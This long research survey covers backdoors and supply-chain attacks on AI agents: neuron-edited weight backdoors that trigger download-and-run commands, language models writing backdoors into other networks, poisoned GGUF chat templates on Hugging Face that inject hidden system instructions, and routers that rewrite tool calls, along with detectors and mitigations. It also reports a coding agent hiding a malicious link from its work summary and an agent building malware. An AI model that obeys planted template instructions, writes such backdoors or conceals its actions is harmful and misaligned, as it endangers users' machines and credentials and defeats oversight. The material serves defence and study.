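Only seven of the 23 example runs contained the trigger. The 23 runs were enough to install the backdoor in Nemotron, and the extra data mainly kept the model's ordinary behaviour closer to the original, cutting the divergence on trigger-free text from 0.018 to 0.0022. Qwen's ordinary behaviour barely changed with either amount of data, but the attack worked only half the time with 23 runs and needed the larger set to become fairly dependable. The Hacker News reports success rates from 51% to 99.5% for Qwen and Gemma across all set-ups. The paper's abstract calls these two models "equally vulnerable", which is too strong, because an attacker can backdoor all three models but the attack with 23 runs is reliable only on the smallest.

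The researchers measured these rates by giving the edited model the text of a recorded session and checking whether it predicted every payload token when given the correct tokens before it. They also let Nemotron write freely for up to two responses, with real tool results. It produced the payload in 98.9% of runs with the trigger in the request and 98.7% of runs with the trigger appearing later, so testing on recorded text had not inflated the rates for this model.

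In free writing, the payload did leak with the later kind of trigger, appearing in 0.14% of trigger-free runs, or about three out of 2,169. At that rate, an organisation that ran 1,000 agent sessions a day would see one or two stray commands daily, and anyone who kept a log of commands would have a fair chance of noticing them.

Ordinary benchmarks would probably not expose the edit. The clean Qwen model solved 61.7% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and its two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 problems, the clean model solved 65.8% and the edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%. The largest relative drop was on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The clean model completed 41 of the 88 tasks, and each edited version completed 37. Each task was attempted only once, so the four-task difference could be due to chance.

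### The problem of the agent's format

Harnesses accept commands in different formats. The payload in the main experiments was the command without any such formatting, so a usable tool call may need more tokens and therefore more neurons.

Zeng and colleagues tried to make a single edit to Qwen work in many formats. They edited 60 neurons using example runs rewritten into 15 formats, with a payload that deletes a decoy folder. On new tasks, the model produced the complete action in 74.8% of triggered runs in mini-swe-agent's format and 26.2% in terminus-2's, both among the 15. In the format of a third harness, swe-agent, which was not used in making the edit, it did so in 22 of 55 runs (40%).

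In 88 of the 96 failed terminus-2 runs, the model got every token of the command right but made mistakes in the brackets and separators around it. An attacker who knows the victim's harness can fit the edit to its format and avoid many of these errors. Someone who uploads a model for strangers to download has to guess which harness they will use, and a popular one is a reasonable choice.

A complete attack has worked at least once. The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which Nemotron, with ten edited neurons, worked normally for three turns while repairing a web server. Then the server returned a connection error, and the model output a command that downloaded a script and ran it with full administrator rights inside the test container. One demonstration is not enough to estimate a success rate, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they still need tests in which triggered models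 act freely from start to finish.

### Language models that write the edits themselves

Lazarus still needs people who can carry out a specialised procedure, but other work from the same month suggests that this requirement is weakening. Researchers have begun to study weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model directly reads and changes another network's weights, guided by a plain-language description. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a legitimate use, in which a language model raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights.

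Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of three small networks and asked them to add a backdoor to each. The models received no task examples and could not run the network they were changing. All five succeeded on a simple recogniser of handwritten digits, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six numbers. Four succeeded on an image classifier, but only Astra succeeded on a news classifier built from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Its edit changed 0.02% of the weights and made the classifier put every article with the trigger in the wrong category, while accuracy on normal articles fell from 94.8% to 94.5%. The other four models' edits worked on at most 3.5% of articles with the trigger.

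These tasks are much easier than controlling an agent, since the backdoor has to force one label instead of a whole command. Wang and colleagues also lack complete records of repeated attempts, so their results show that such edits are possible but not how often a request would succeed.

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks closer to Lazarus, in which agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 backdoored five models that interpret images, using a trigger too faint for a person to see. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content, and the edited versions passed 93% to 100% of triggered images that they would otherwise have rejected. The other two answer questions about documents, and they returned the attacker's text in 78% to 100% of cases. The agents could not train the target model but could run it, and they did so between 2,200 and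 3,600 times for each completed edit of a content screener. Every attack cost less than $30.

Although the agents had no internet access, they arrived at much the same design as Lazarus for the screening models that write out their answers, reusing quiet neurons and assigning one to each token of the forced output. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run and let the others finish. The instructions had presented the job as harmless weight editing, which may explain why the filters did not react more often.

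*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* cautions that a successful edit may come from search rather than an understanding of the weights. That could apply to Dabholkar and colleagues' agents, which tested their edits thousands of times, but hardly to Wang and colleagues' editors, which could not test anything. The distinction matters less to a defender than the low cost of an attack. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model turned a plain-text request into a finished backdoor in 16.5 minutes for $1.74, using one consumer graphics card.

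### Detection without a clean copy

A Lazarus neuron has to outweigh every other influence on the next token, and this leaves traces in its weights. Its down weights tend to be unusually large and to point at a single token. Its gate and up weights tend to point in the same direction, which is uncommon in ordinary neurons.

Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five such measurements of the last feed-forward layer. Three came from their analysis of the attack, and two from studying how a language model had identified edited checkpoints. The detector works without an original checkpoint for comparison. They assembled 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, used about 70% of them to set the detector's weighting, and tested it on the rest. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

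Whether those rates are good enough depends on how common edited checkpoints are. Suppose that 1 checkpoint in 1,000 on a model-sharing site contains such an edit. Among 100,000 checkpoints, 100 are edited, and the detector flags about 91 of them. It also flags 9.7% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is about 9,690. The share of flagged checkpoints that really contain an edit is

91 / (91 + 9,690) ≈ 0.009,

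or about 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The site would have to investigate roughly 98 checkpoints in every 1,000 to find the one that matters.

The false-positive rate is uncertain because it rests on three errors among only 31 clean checkpoints. The true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 26%. Even at 2%, fewer than 5% of the flagged checkpoints would actually have been edited. The rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

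The detector is still useful for narrowing the search. Passing the check lowers the chance that a checkpoint contains an edit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If a company believes that someone has broken into its storage and puts the chance of tampering at 1 in 10, a flag raises that chance to about 51%.

A more serious weakness is that the test checkpoints closely resembled the ones used to build the detector. All 114 edited checkpoints came from the same method applied to the same three models, and many differed only in a few settings. Another method could leave different traces. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, 10 of 17 edits that spread their changes over many weights altered the measured weight sizes by less than 1%, too little for a simple size check to detect. That study did not include the Microsoft detector, which also checks directions, but it shows that a backdoor does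 not need a few unusually large neurons.

Language models can do the inspection directly. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours for each and no hint about where to look. Astra correctly flagged 72.8% of the edited checkpoints and gave no verdict on the rest. Of the 103 clean checkpoints, it wrongly flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102, so it never declared a checkpoint clean. Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 93.2% of the clean checkpoints but also declared 41.2% of the edited ones clean. If 1 in 1,000 checkpoints were edited, about 7% of Astra's alarms and 3% of Opus 5.5's would be correct.

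Dabholkar and colleagues report that their own auditing agent flagged every model they had backdoored and no clean ones. But they had only seven finished backdoors to test it on, all made by agents following the same instructions.

A user could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. One older defence, pruning, deletes neurons that stay quiet on ordinary text and then retrains the model slightly. Dormant neurons are natural candidates for deletion, but Zeng and colleagues say that their dormancy does not establish whether a particular pruning rule would remove the payload. Compression is less promising, because when Dabholkar and colleagues compressed their edited models, some backdoors survived, and in the other cases the model's normal answers usually got much worse too.

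### Comparison with the declared base

Most modified models on public sites are listed with the model they derive from. A user who can obtain that base model from its maker can subtract its weights from those of the modified model. Ordinary fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, usually by small amounts. Lazarus makes large changes to a few vectors, three for each neuron. If someone edits seven neurons of an otherwise untouched model, the difference is zero everywhere except in 21 vectors, so the user can tell that the model was altered without any statistical judgement.

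Comparing a checkpoint with its original weights gives much stronger evidence than scanning the checkpoint alone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the paper's authors, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison. The article also reports Microsoft's advice to compare every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and again after each update.

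The comparison becomes harder as the legitimate changes grow. A fine-tuned model differs from its base almost everywhere, so the user has to look for a few vectors that changed far more than the rest. An attacker could try to hide the edit by fine-tuning the model more heavily or by spreading the edit over many weights, as in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*. If the model has been compressed, the user first has to compress the base in the same way to get a fair comparison.

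Sometimes the user has no base model to compare against. A company may publish only the finished version of a model, a volunteer may merge several models without recording which ones, or the maker may have withdrawn the original. The publisher can also lie about the base, although comparing against the wrong one would often reveal large differences throughout the network. In all these cases the user has only the weaker methods, such as the detector or an audit by a language model.

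A comparison also won't reveal the edit if the base contains it, because the two copies will match. The user needs a reason to trust the base, which usually means trusting the company that made it.

### Insiders with access to the weights

That trust may be misplaced even when the company is honest, because an employee with permission to change the weights could plant the backdoor before release. Zeng and colleagues treat this as the private-model equivalent of a malicious upload to a public site. An outsider could do the same with a stolen account or by breaking into the systems that store models and prepare them for use.

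Lazarus suits such an insider well. It needs only a few example runs and brief access to the finished model file, whereas poisoning a large model's training data means adding documents that colleagues may inspect and then waiting for a long training run. An insider may also know which harness the company's agents use, and so wouldn't have to guess the formats. If the edit comes after the company has finished its safety tests, those tests never cover the edited model. Customers would then receive the backdoor from the official source under the official name, so the usual advice to prefer official releases would not protect them.

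Unlike its customers, the company can keep the original model. If nobody is supposed to change the model between the end of training and deployment, the original and deployed files should be identical, and a checksum will reveal a change to even one number. This check works only if the insider cannot also replace the stored original or its checksum. If the edit was made before the company saved its reference copy, engineers would have to compare successive training checkpoints and look for a few neurons that changed abruptly. A digital signature also cannot reveal an edit made before the file was signed.

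Customers who rent a model over the internet cannot inspect its weights, so they can only limit what a triggered command could do. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises running agent-generated code in an isolated environment, restricting outbound connections, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. Restricting connections would keep a download-and-run payload from fetching its script.

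## Hugging Face models turned malicious by a later update

The backdoors described so far come from laboratories, but in November 2026 a researcher found malicious model files that people were already downloading. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a report for the security project Malspark, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious repositories belonging to two accounts, with a total of 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Both accounts hid instructions to the model in the chat template.

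All five repositories held GGUF files, each of which combines a model's compressed weights, settings and chat template. People run these files on their own computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that model makers usually publish only the full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the GGUF versions. People who run a well-known model at home therefore often download a version made by someone they don't know.

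### The timeline

The account Mir2k appeared on 22 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), it created 14 repositories that day. It left 12 empty and named them after models that people expected to come out soon. On 22 and 24 November, it filled the other two with "uncensored" models, meaning models altered to refuse fewer requests. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with this or a similar tag in July, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

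Each Mir2k file ended with a Windows remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker spy on and control a computer. This one could also steal passwords saved in browsers. The model still worked normally because the header of a GGUF file lists where the weights are, and the software that loads the file ignores anything after them. The chat templates were clean at this stage.

On 26 November Mir2k replaced the templates with ones containing a hidden instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, a Windows shell. Running that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the account changed the templates twice that day, about nine hours apart. The first version looked for the model file in one fixed location and the second searched the user's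 whole profile, so the attacker was apparently still getting the method to work.

The other account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on 21 and 22 November. These files contained no hidden program, and their templates seem to have been malicious from the start. When a user's message contains a phrase common in questions, the template inserts a fake system instruction for an agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

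All five repositories were still online when Düzgün's report came out on 27 November. Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day, but a copy of one timdedid model remained in Ollama's public library. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found the copy on 29 November, when it had 173 downloads, and confirmed from its hash that it was the same file Düzgün had analysed.

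### What early and late downloaders received

Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan without the instruction that leads users to start it. Loading the model did not run the trojan, so it remained inactive on their disks. People who downloaded later received the same trojan and a model whose output repeatedly included the command to start it. Early downloaders could also receive that model by fetching the newest version.

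Even with the late version, someone had to run the command that appeared at the start of the answer. Most harnesses execute only tool calls, so they would probably have treated the command as ordinary text. The timdedid template was more dangerous for agents because it contained an instruction to make a tool call, which a harness can execute without a person copying and running a command. The attack still worked only if the model followed the instruction and the harness allowed the command.

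Düzgün's report explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although the report's title calls the downloads "victims". One person can download a file several times, and researchers and automated systems download files too. Cornelißen notes that the number of infected computers is unknown.

The counts give some idea of how many downloads included the altered template. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan on 26 November. The two Mir2k models accounted for most of the 926 downloads added by the next day, and for 1,946 of the 2,428 total. Somewhat under half of the Mir2k downloads therefore came after the scan, when the files probably had the new template. Faisal mentions a later count of 2,807 for all five models, but some of the additional downloads may have come from people investigating the report.

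### How a template changes what the model reads

A chat template builds the model's entire input for each request, using special markers to separate the system message from the user's message. It can contain conditions and loops. Legitimate templates need these to list tools or turn a model's reasoning on and off, but an attacker can also use them to add a sentence to the input.

Fogel and colleagues define the attack in these terms. Let T be the original template, m the conversation, t the trigger and p the attacker's instruction. The altered template T′ produces

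T′(m) = p followed by T(m) if the user's latest message contains t, and T(m) otherwise.

The instruction p goes into the system message, before anything the agent's operator has written there. Since system messages have priority, a model that obeys p is doing what its developers trained it to do. The weights are unchanged, so comparing them with the official ones, the best check against an edit like Lazarus, would show no difference.

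When the trigger is absent, the original and altered templates produce exactly the same text. The backdoor therefore cannot leak its payload on ordinary requests, unlike backdoors in the weights, which did so in some of the models in earlier experiments. Anyone who opens the template can read the backdoor, though Fogel and colleagues' addition took fewer than ten lines and a template may run to hundreds.

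*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a variant in which the template adds the same instruction to every conversation, and the model has to detect the trigger. Mir2k's template was cruder than either design, since it had no trigger and put the suspicious line in every answer.

### Tests on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues measured how reliably models follow such instructions. They tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the template either clean or altered and the trigger either present in the request or absent. The planted instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

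The models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average with a clean template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy differed from the clean baseline by 1.7 percentage points on average. Most of that difference presumably comes from the extra words of the trigger phrase, because the altered template changes nothing without it.

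In a second test, the instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. The models did so in 90% of triggered cases when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment, and 67% when they had to encode it. The paper's abstract gives success rates above 80%, which is true only of the first two figures.

The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, which are inference engines (programs that load and run a model). On average, success rates stayed within about 5% of the llama.cpp results. This is expected because each engine gives the model the same text.

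The results varied more for agents. Fogel and colleagues ran agents 3,868 times across two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, where agents handle banking, travel and office tasks, the triggered attack succeeded in 68.9% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. In Agent Security Bench, which offers the agent one hostile tool among legitimate ones, the attack succeeded in 83% of runs with Mistral-8B. GPT-OSS-20B chose the hostile tool in 33.5% of runs, but it also did so in 17.2% of runs with a clean template and no trigger.

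In most AgentDojo runs where the attack failed, Qwen3-8B either considered only the user's task while reasoning or ran out of tokens before finishing, rather than refusing the planted instruction. When the attack worked, the model's written reasoning always mentioned the instruction and gave it priority, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could have detected the attack. These failures also cast some doubt on the timdedid attack, which used a much smaller model from the same family. Nobody has reported how often that model obeys its template.

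Defences against prompt injection did little because they cover documents and tool results, and the planted instruction does not arrive through either. In AgentDojo, marking off outside text made no measurable difference. Two similar defences in Agent Security Bench left the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B at 78.7% and 82.0%. A third, which adds warnings to the prompt, cut that rate to 36.2% but also reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks to zero.

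Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on two widely used, unmodified agent programs. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. A coding agent inserted a link to a hostile script into a web application it was preparing for release and did not mention the link in its summary of the work. The script later stole login data from people who opened the application. These trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the attack can work all the way from the downloaded file to the theft.

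The researchers had warned Hugging Face about such templates in June 2025. Hugging Face replied within a week that this was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio's makers said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Pillar Security, where two of the researchers work, published a description of the attack the following month. The attack's first known use on Hugging Face came 16 months later.

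### Models that run code on loading

A few days before Düzgün's report, the software-security company JFrog described malicious Hugging Face models of an older type (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). On 24 November, a new account published a program for stealing passwords and access keys, disguised as a small Llama model. The program ran as soon as someone loaded the "model" with an option that lets a repository run its own code.

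An AI agent had built and uploaded the files. The agent's own test set off the program 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's secret keys. Five hours later the account released a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

This attack is easier to prevent than a malicious template, because the loading software can refuse to run code. The current default settings of PyTorch and Transformers, two common software libraries, block the two backup methods in the first JFrog model. One of those methods was a template designed to escape the restricted environment in which Transformers runs it. The timdedid template only produces text, so it does not need to escape.

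Attackers can also bypass such safeguards. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in another Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

### Which remedies would have worked

Hugging Face keeps the history of each repository, so a user can pin a model to one revision and ignore later changes. Anyone who had pinned a Mir2k revision from before 26 November would have kept the clean template, and the trojan would have stayed inactive. Pinning would not have helped anyone who first downloaded the model after the change, because they would have pinned the malicious version. It would not have helped with the timdedid models either. Pinning gives users time to inspect an update before adopting it, but they also need to inspect the first version they download.

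Hashes have a similar limit. A hash recorded before the update would have revealed the change to the Mir2k templates, but the hash listed beside a malicious file matches that file. After the discovery, Cornelißen used a hash to identify the copy on Ollama without downloading the model. Defenders can use a list of known bad hashes to find renamed copies in the same way, but an attacker can evade it by changing a single character of the template.

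A digital signature also identifies who signed the file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a scheme for signing models in which each signature covers the hashes of all the model's files. The scheme's best-known user in 2026 is Nvidia, which signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. GGUF files on Hugging Face generally have no signature and no record of how they were made, according to Fogel and colleagues.

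A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. Mir2k could have put valid signatures on both versions of its models. Signing would have protected only users who accept files solely from a short list of publishers. That restriction would have excluded all five repositories, but also most of the volunteers who compress models.

Signatures work better against a different threat, an intruder who replaces an honest publisher's files. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, and OpenAI has disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, though *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the company's findings cover only what it examined. If publishers had signed their models with keys kept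 outside Hugging Face, users could have checked for themselves whether the files had been altered.

Mir2k could not have hidden the trojan in a Safetensors file, a common alternative to GGUF, because the Safetensors loader rejects files with extra data after the weights. But Safetensors models also come with a chat template, in a separate file, so the attacker could have used it to make the model offer a command that downloads the trojan. The timdedid attack would have worked unchanged with Safetensors.

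Scanning found the models, although Hugging Face's own scanners had missed them. Those scanners look mainly for known malware and for code that runs on loading. Fogel and colleagues had uploaded a model with a poisoned template as a test, and it passed every check. The virus scan also covers only files under 2 GB, as Cornelißen points out, and many language models are larger even when compressed. The scanners can also miss malware that runs on loading. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a fake model that stayed up for three days in March and was downloaded 108 times, while each scanner either reported no issue or had not finished.

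Düzgün's scan read only the beginning and end of each GGUF file and examined 572,184 templates without running them. A check for data after the weights would have flagged the Mir2k files as soon as they were uploaded, two to four days before the templates changed. Checking only the templates would have found nothing wrong until 26 November, so a site has to scan files again after every update.

Template scanners have to recognise many forms of attack. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for templates that search the user's message for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. That pattern fits the timdedid template but not Mir2k's, which had no trigger. An attacker can also disguise the phrase by encoding it. False alarms are also a problem, because the five malicious repositories were among 226,310 with GGUF files, about 1 in 45,000. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean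 repositories would raise about 226 false alarms while looking for these five. Düzgün had to remove test files and research samples by hand.

There may be fewer templates to review than it seems. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. A site could review each template once and hold back any upload with a new one until someone had read it. That would have caught both attacks, but it would also delay honest publishers who customise their templates.

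Users can also avoid the problem by supplying their own template, which both llama.cpp and Ollama accept in place of the one in the file. With the official template from the original model's maker, the Mir2k models would not have offered the command and the timdedid models would not have received the fake instruction, no matter when the user downloaded the files. The user has to get the template from the maker's own repository, since Pillar Security warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Replacing the template takes little effort, but it would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

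## API routers that rewrite an agent's tool calls

An agent running on an authentic model with a clean template can still receive a harmful command if someone changes the model's response on its way back, and a router's operator is well placed to do this. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers and found nine that inserted malicious code into agents' tool calls. Three months later, in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents and found that their built-in automatic checks stopped none of the tool calls altered in this way.

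### Why developers use routers

Most of the reasons for using a router are mundane. It saves developers from managing separate accounts and can switch to another provider when the first is down. OpenRouter, a large commercial service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to Fu and colleagues. By their count, LiteLLM, an open-source router that attackers compromised in 2026, has been downloaded more than 240 million times from one software-distribution site.

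Other developers use routers because they want a lower price or live where American AI companies do not sell access. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes the resellers who serve mainland China, whose routers are often called relays. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. The cheapest relay Lenhard tracks sells at a median discount of 97.8%, and the tenth cheapest takes 94.1% off the official price. The supply chain behind these offers begins with merchants who obtain accounts in bulk, so a buyer may know little about who handles the traffic.

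Estimates of the size of this market vary widely. The headline of Markovic (2026) is *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, but the article's summary mentions "over 10,800" relay servers.

### One tool call through an honest and a dishonest router

A router decrypts the agent's traffic and encrypts it again for the provider. TLS, the encryption protocol used by "https" web addresses, does not prevent this, because it only protects the connection between two endpoints and confirms that the agent has reached the address the developer entered. A developer who uses a router enters the router's address, so the router is the endpoint, and TLS is designed to let the endpoint decrypt the request.

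Suppose a coding agent finds that a test fails because a software library is missing. The harness sends a request to the model through the router, which decrypts it, checks which model the developer wants, picks a provider account and forwards the request. The model returns a shell command that downloads the library's installer from its official site. An honest router counts the tokens for billing and passes the tool call on unchanged. The harness runs the command, the installer adds the library, and the agent reruns the test.

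A dishonest router does the same until the response comes back, then replaces the installer's address with one the attacker controls. The tool's name and the call's structure stay the same, so the harness receives a valid call and runs it. The attacker's installer can add the real library along with a hidden program, so the test passes and the developer sees a successful repair. In a variant of the attack, the router leaves the address alone and replaces the library's name with that of a malicious library.

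Fu and colleagues put the agent's problem in a formula. Let q be the agent's request, h the history of the task so far and r the provider's response. The router delivers

r̃ = ρ(q, h, r),

where ρ stands for whatever the router does to the response. If the router is honest, r̃ is the same as r. The agent receives only r̃. It can judge whether r̃ looks suspicious, but it cannot check whether r̃ differs from r, because it never sees r.

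The router also carries the next request, which normally includes the altered call in its history. A careful operator could restore the original call before forwarding that request, so that the change wouldn't appear in the input to the provider's model either.

Certificate pinning makes a program accept only one particular server certificate. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a close reading of Liu and colleagues' full text, explains that pinning can confirm that the agent has reached the right router, but not that the router passed on what the model wrote. A provider could sign its responses so that agents could detect changes, but Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs tool calls.

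A request may also pass through several routers. In one example from the study, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller gets it from a larger aggregator, which sends its traffic through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter forwards it to the company that runs the model. All four can read and change everything, but the developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the other three.

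A router's operator can also copy the passwords, access keys and private source code that pass through it. The agent cannot detect this because every response arrives unchanged.

### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public online communities. Most of the free ones ran on one of two open-source templates, which let almost anyone set up a router quickly.

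In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers tested each router by opening an account, connecting a coding agent in a sandbox, and giving it tasks that call for shell commands, software installation and file edits. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate AI agent then reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call so that the agent would run a command or install a package under an attacker's control, so harmless reformatting did not count.

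The researchers also planted secrets in the traffic. Some were canary credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. These are working access keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of them reveals a theft. Another was the private key to a wallet that held a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ether.

The table gives Liu and colleagues' results, with the split between paid and free routers from the close reading.

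| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers that injected code only under certain conditions are among the eight free ones in the row above. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests. The other altered calls only in sessions that ran commands without asking for approval, and only if the project was written in Rust or Go. Someone who tested either router with ten requests would find nothing wrong. But the 50-request delay gives real users little protection, since a coding agent can make that many requests in a single task.

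Copied credentials do get used. Someone emptied the planted wallet even though it held less than $50. The count of 17 probably understates the copying, because it misses any operator who stored the key for later or looked only for other kinds of secret. The routers' operators may not have been the thieves in every case, since someone further along the chain could have used the key.

These figures are too limited to tell whether paying makes a router safer. The rate was 3.6% for paid routers (1 of 28) and 2% for free routers (8 of 400), but with only 28 paid routers, the true paid rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 18%. The share of users affected could also differ greatly from the share of routers, because one popular router can carry more traffic than hundreds of obscure ones.

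### Leaked keys and decoy relays

An honest router can still expose its users if it sends their traffic through someone else's compromised account or server. To study this, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers ran 100 million tokens through it, exposing the contents of more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers had picked up the key.

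The researchers also set up decoy relay servers with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other operators then began sending their customers' traffic through them. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

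Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that all 440 sessions could execute shell commands. Whoever controlled the decoys could therefore have changed what those agents ran. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", in which the harness executes each command without asking. An attacker would not have needed a disguise or trigger in these sessions, because no one was looking at the commands.

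The 91% figure covers people whose traffic ended up on badly secured relays, and they may be less cautious than other Codex users. But it does show that people use automatic approval with untrusted routers. This combination is the most dangerous because a person who approves each command has a chance to notice a bad one.

### How far the findings extend

Liu and colleagues sampled cheap routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. They excluded enterprise services and invitation-only routers, and they mention OpenRouter and LiteLLM as background but did not test them. Any router's operator can alter traffic in the same way, but a company with contracts and a reputation has more to lose by doing so.

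The count of nine is a minimum for this sample. The researchers sent each router a limited number of requests, so a router that tampers only under conditions those requests didn't meet would have appeared honest.

A more recent study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no confirmed case of injected code in 3,332 responses from 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers asked for code and installation instructions, used software to flag suspicious links, commands and package names, and reviewed those by hand.

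This result is compatible with the earlier one. Suppose that 2.1% of relays inject code, which is the rate Liu and colleagues found (9 out of 428). The chance that 20 relays picked at random include none of them is

(1 − 0.021)^20 ≈ 0.65.

A sample of 20 would therefore contain no such relay about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also sampled a different part of the market, English-language sites that accept credit cards or PayPal. They sent single questions rather than running agent sessions, so they could have missed attacks triggered by a long conversation, a credential or tool execution. For these reasons, they warn against pooling their rates with those from agent studies.

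They did find a smaller problem for agents. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly switched tools off. This happened in the first round of tests but not when the researchers retested 11 to 18 days later. The cause may have been innocent, such as a setting lost when the relay translated a request from one provider's format into another's. A harness should still refuse such a call, and Wu and colleagues advise developers to enforce tool permissions in their own software instead of relying on the relay.

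Secrets can be stolen at AI providers as well as at resellers. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the security company Dragos sent out about two million prompts containing fake secrets, and that attackers used secrets from prompts sent to three AI providers. In some cases Dragos had set an option that tells the provider not to keep any data. OpenRouter has since removed three providers from its service. A user's secrets can therefore be stolen even when the router is honest, because the router forwards them to a provider.

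### From delivery to execution

An altered tool call does not necessarily run, so Liu and colleagues tested whether agents would accept one. They built a malicious router and connected it to the agent programs Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw, then sent 1,000 requests through each program for every type of attack. None of the programs checked whether the response matched what the provider had sent. The altered calls arrived in a valid form in 100% of cases when the router replaced a command, and in 99.6% when it replaced a package name.

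The researchers stress that these are "compatibility measurements, not end-to-end execution rates". A permission prompt could still stop the command, or a sandbox could limit what it does.

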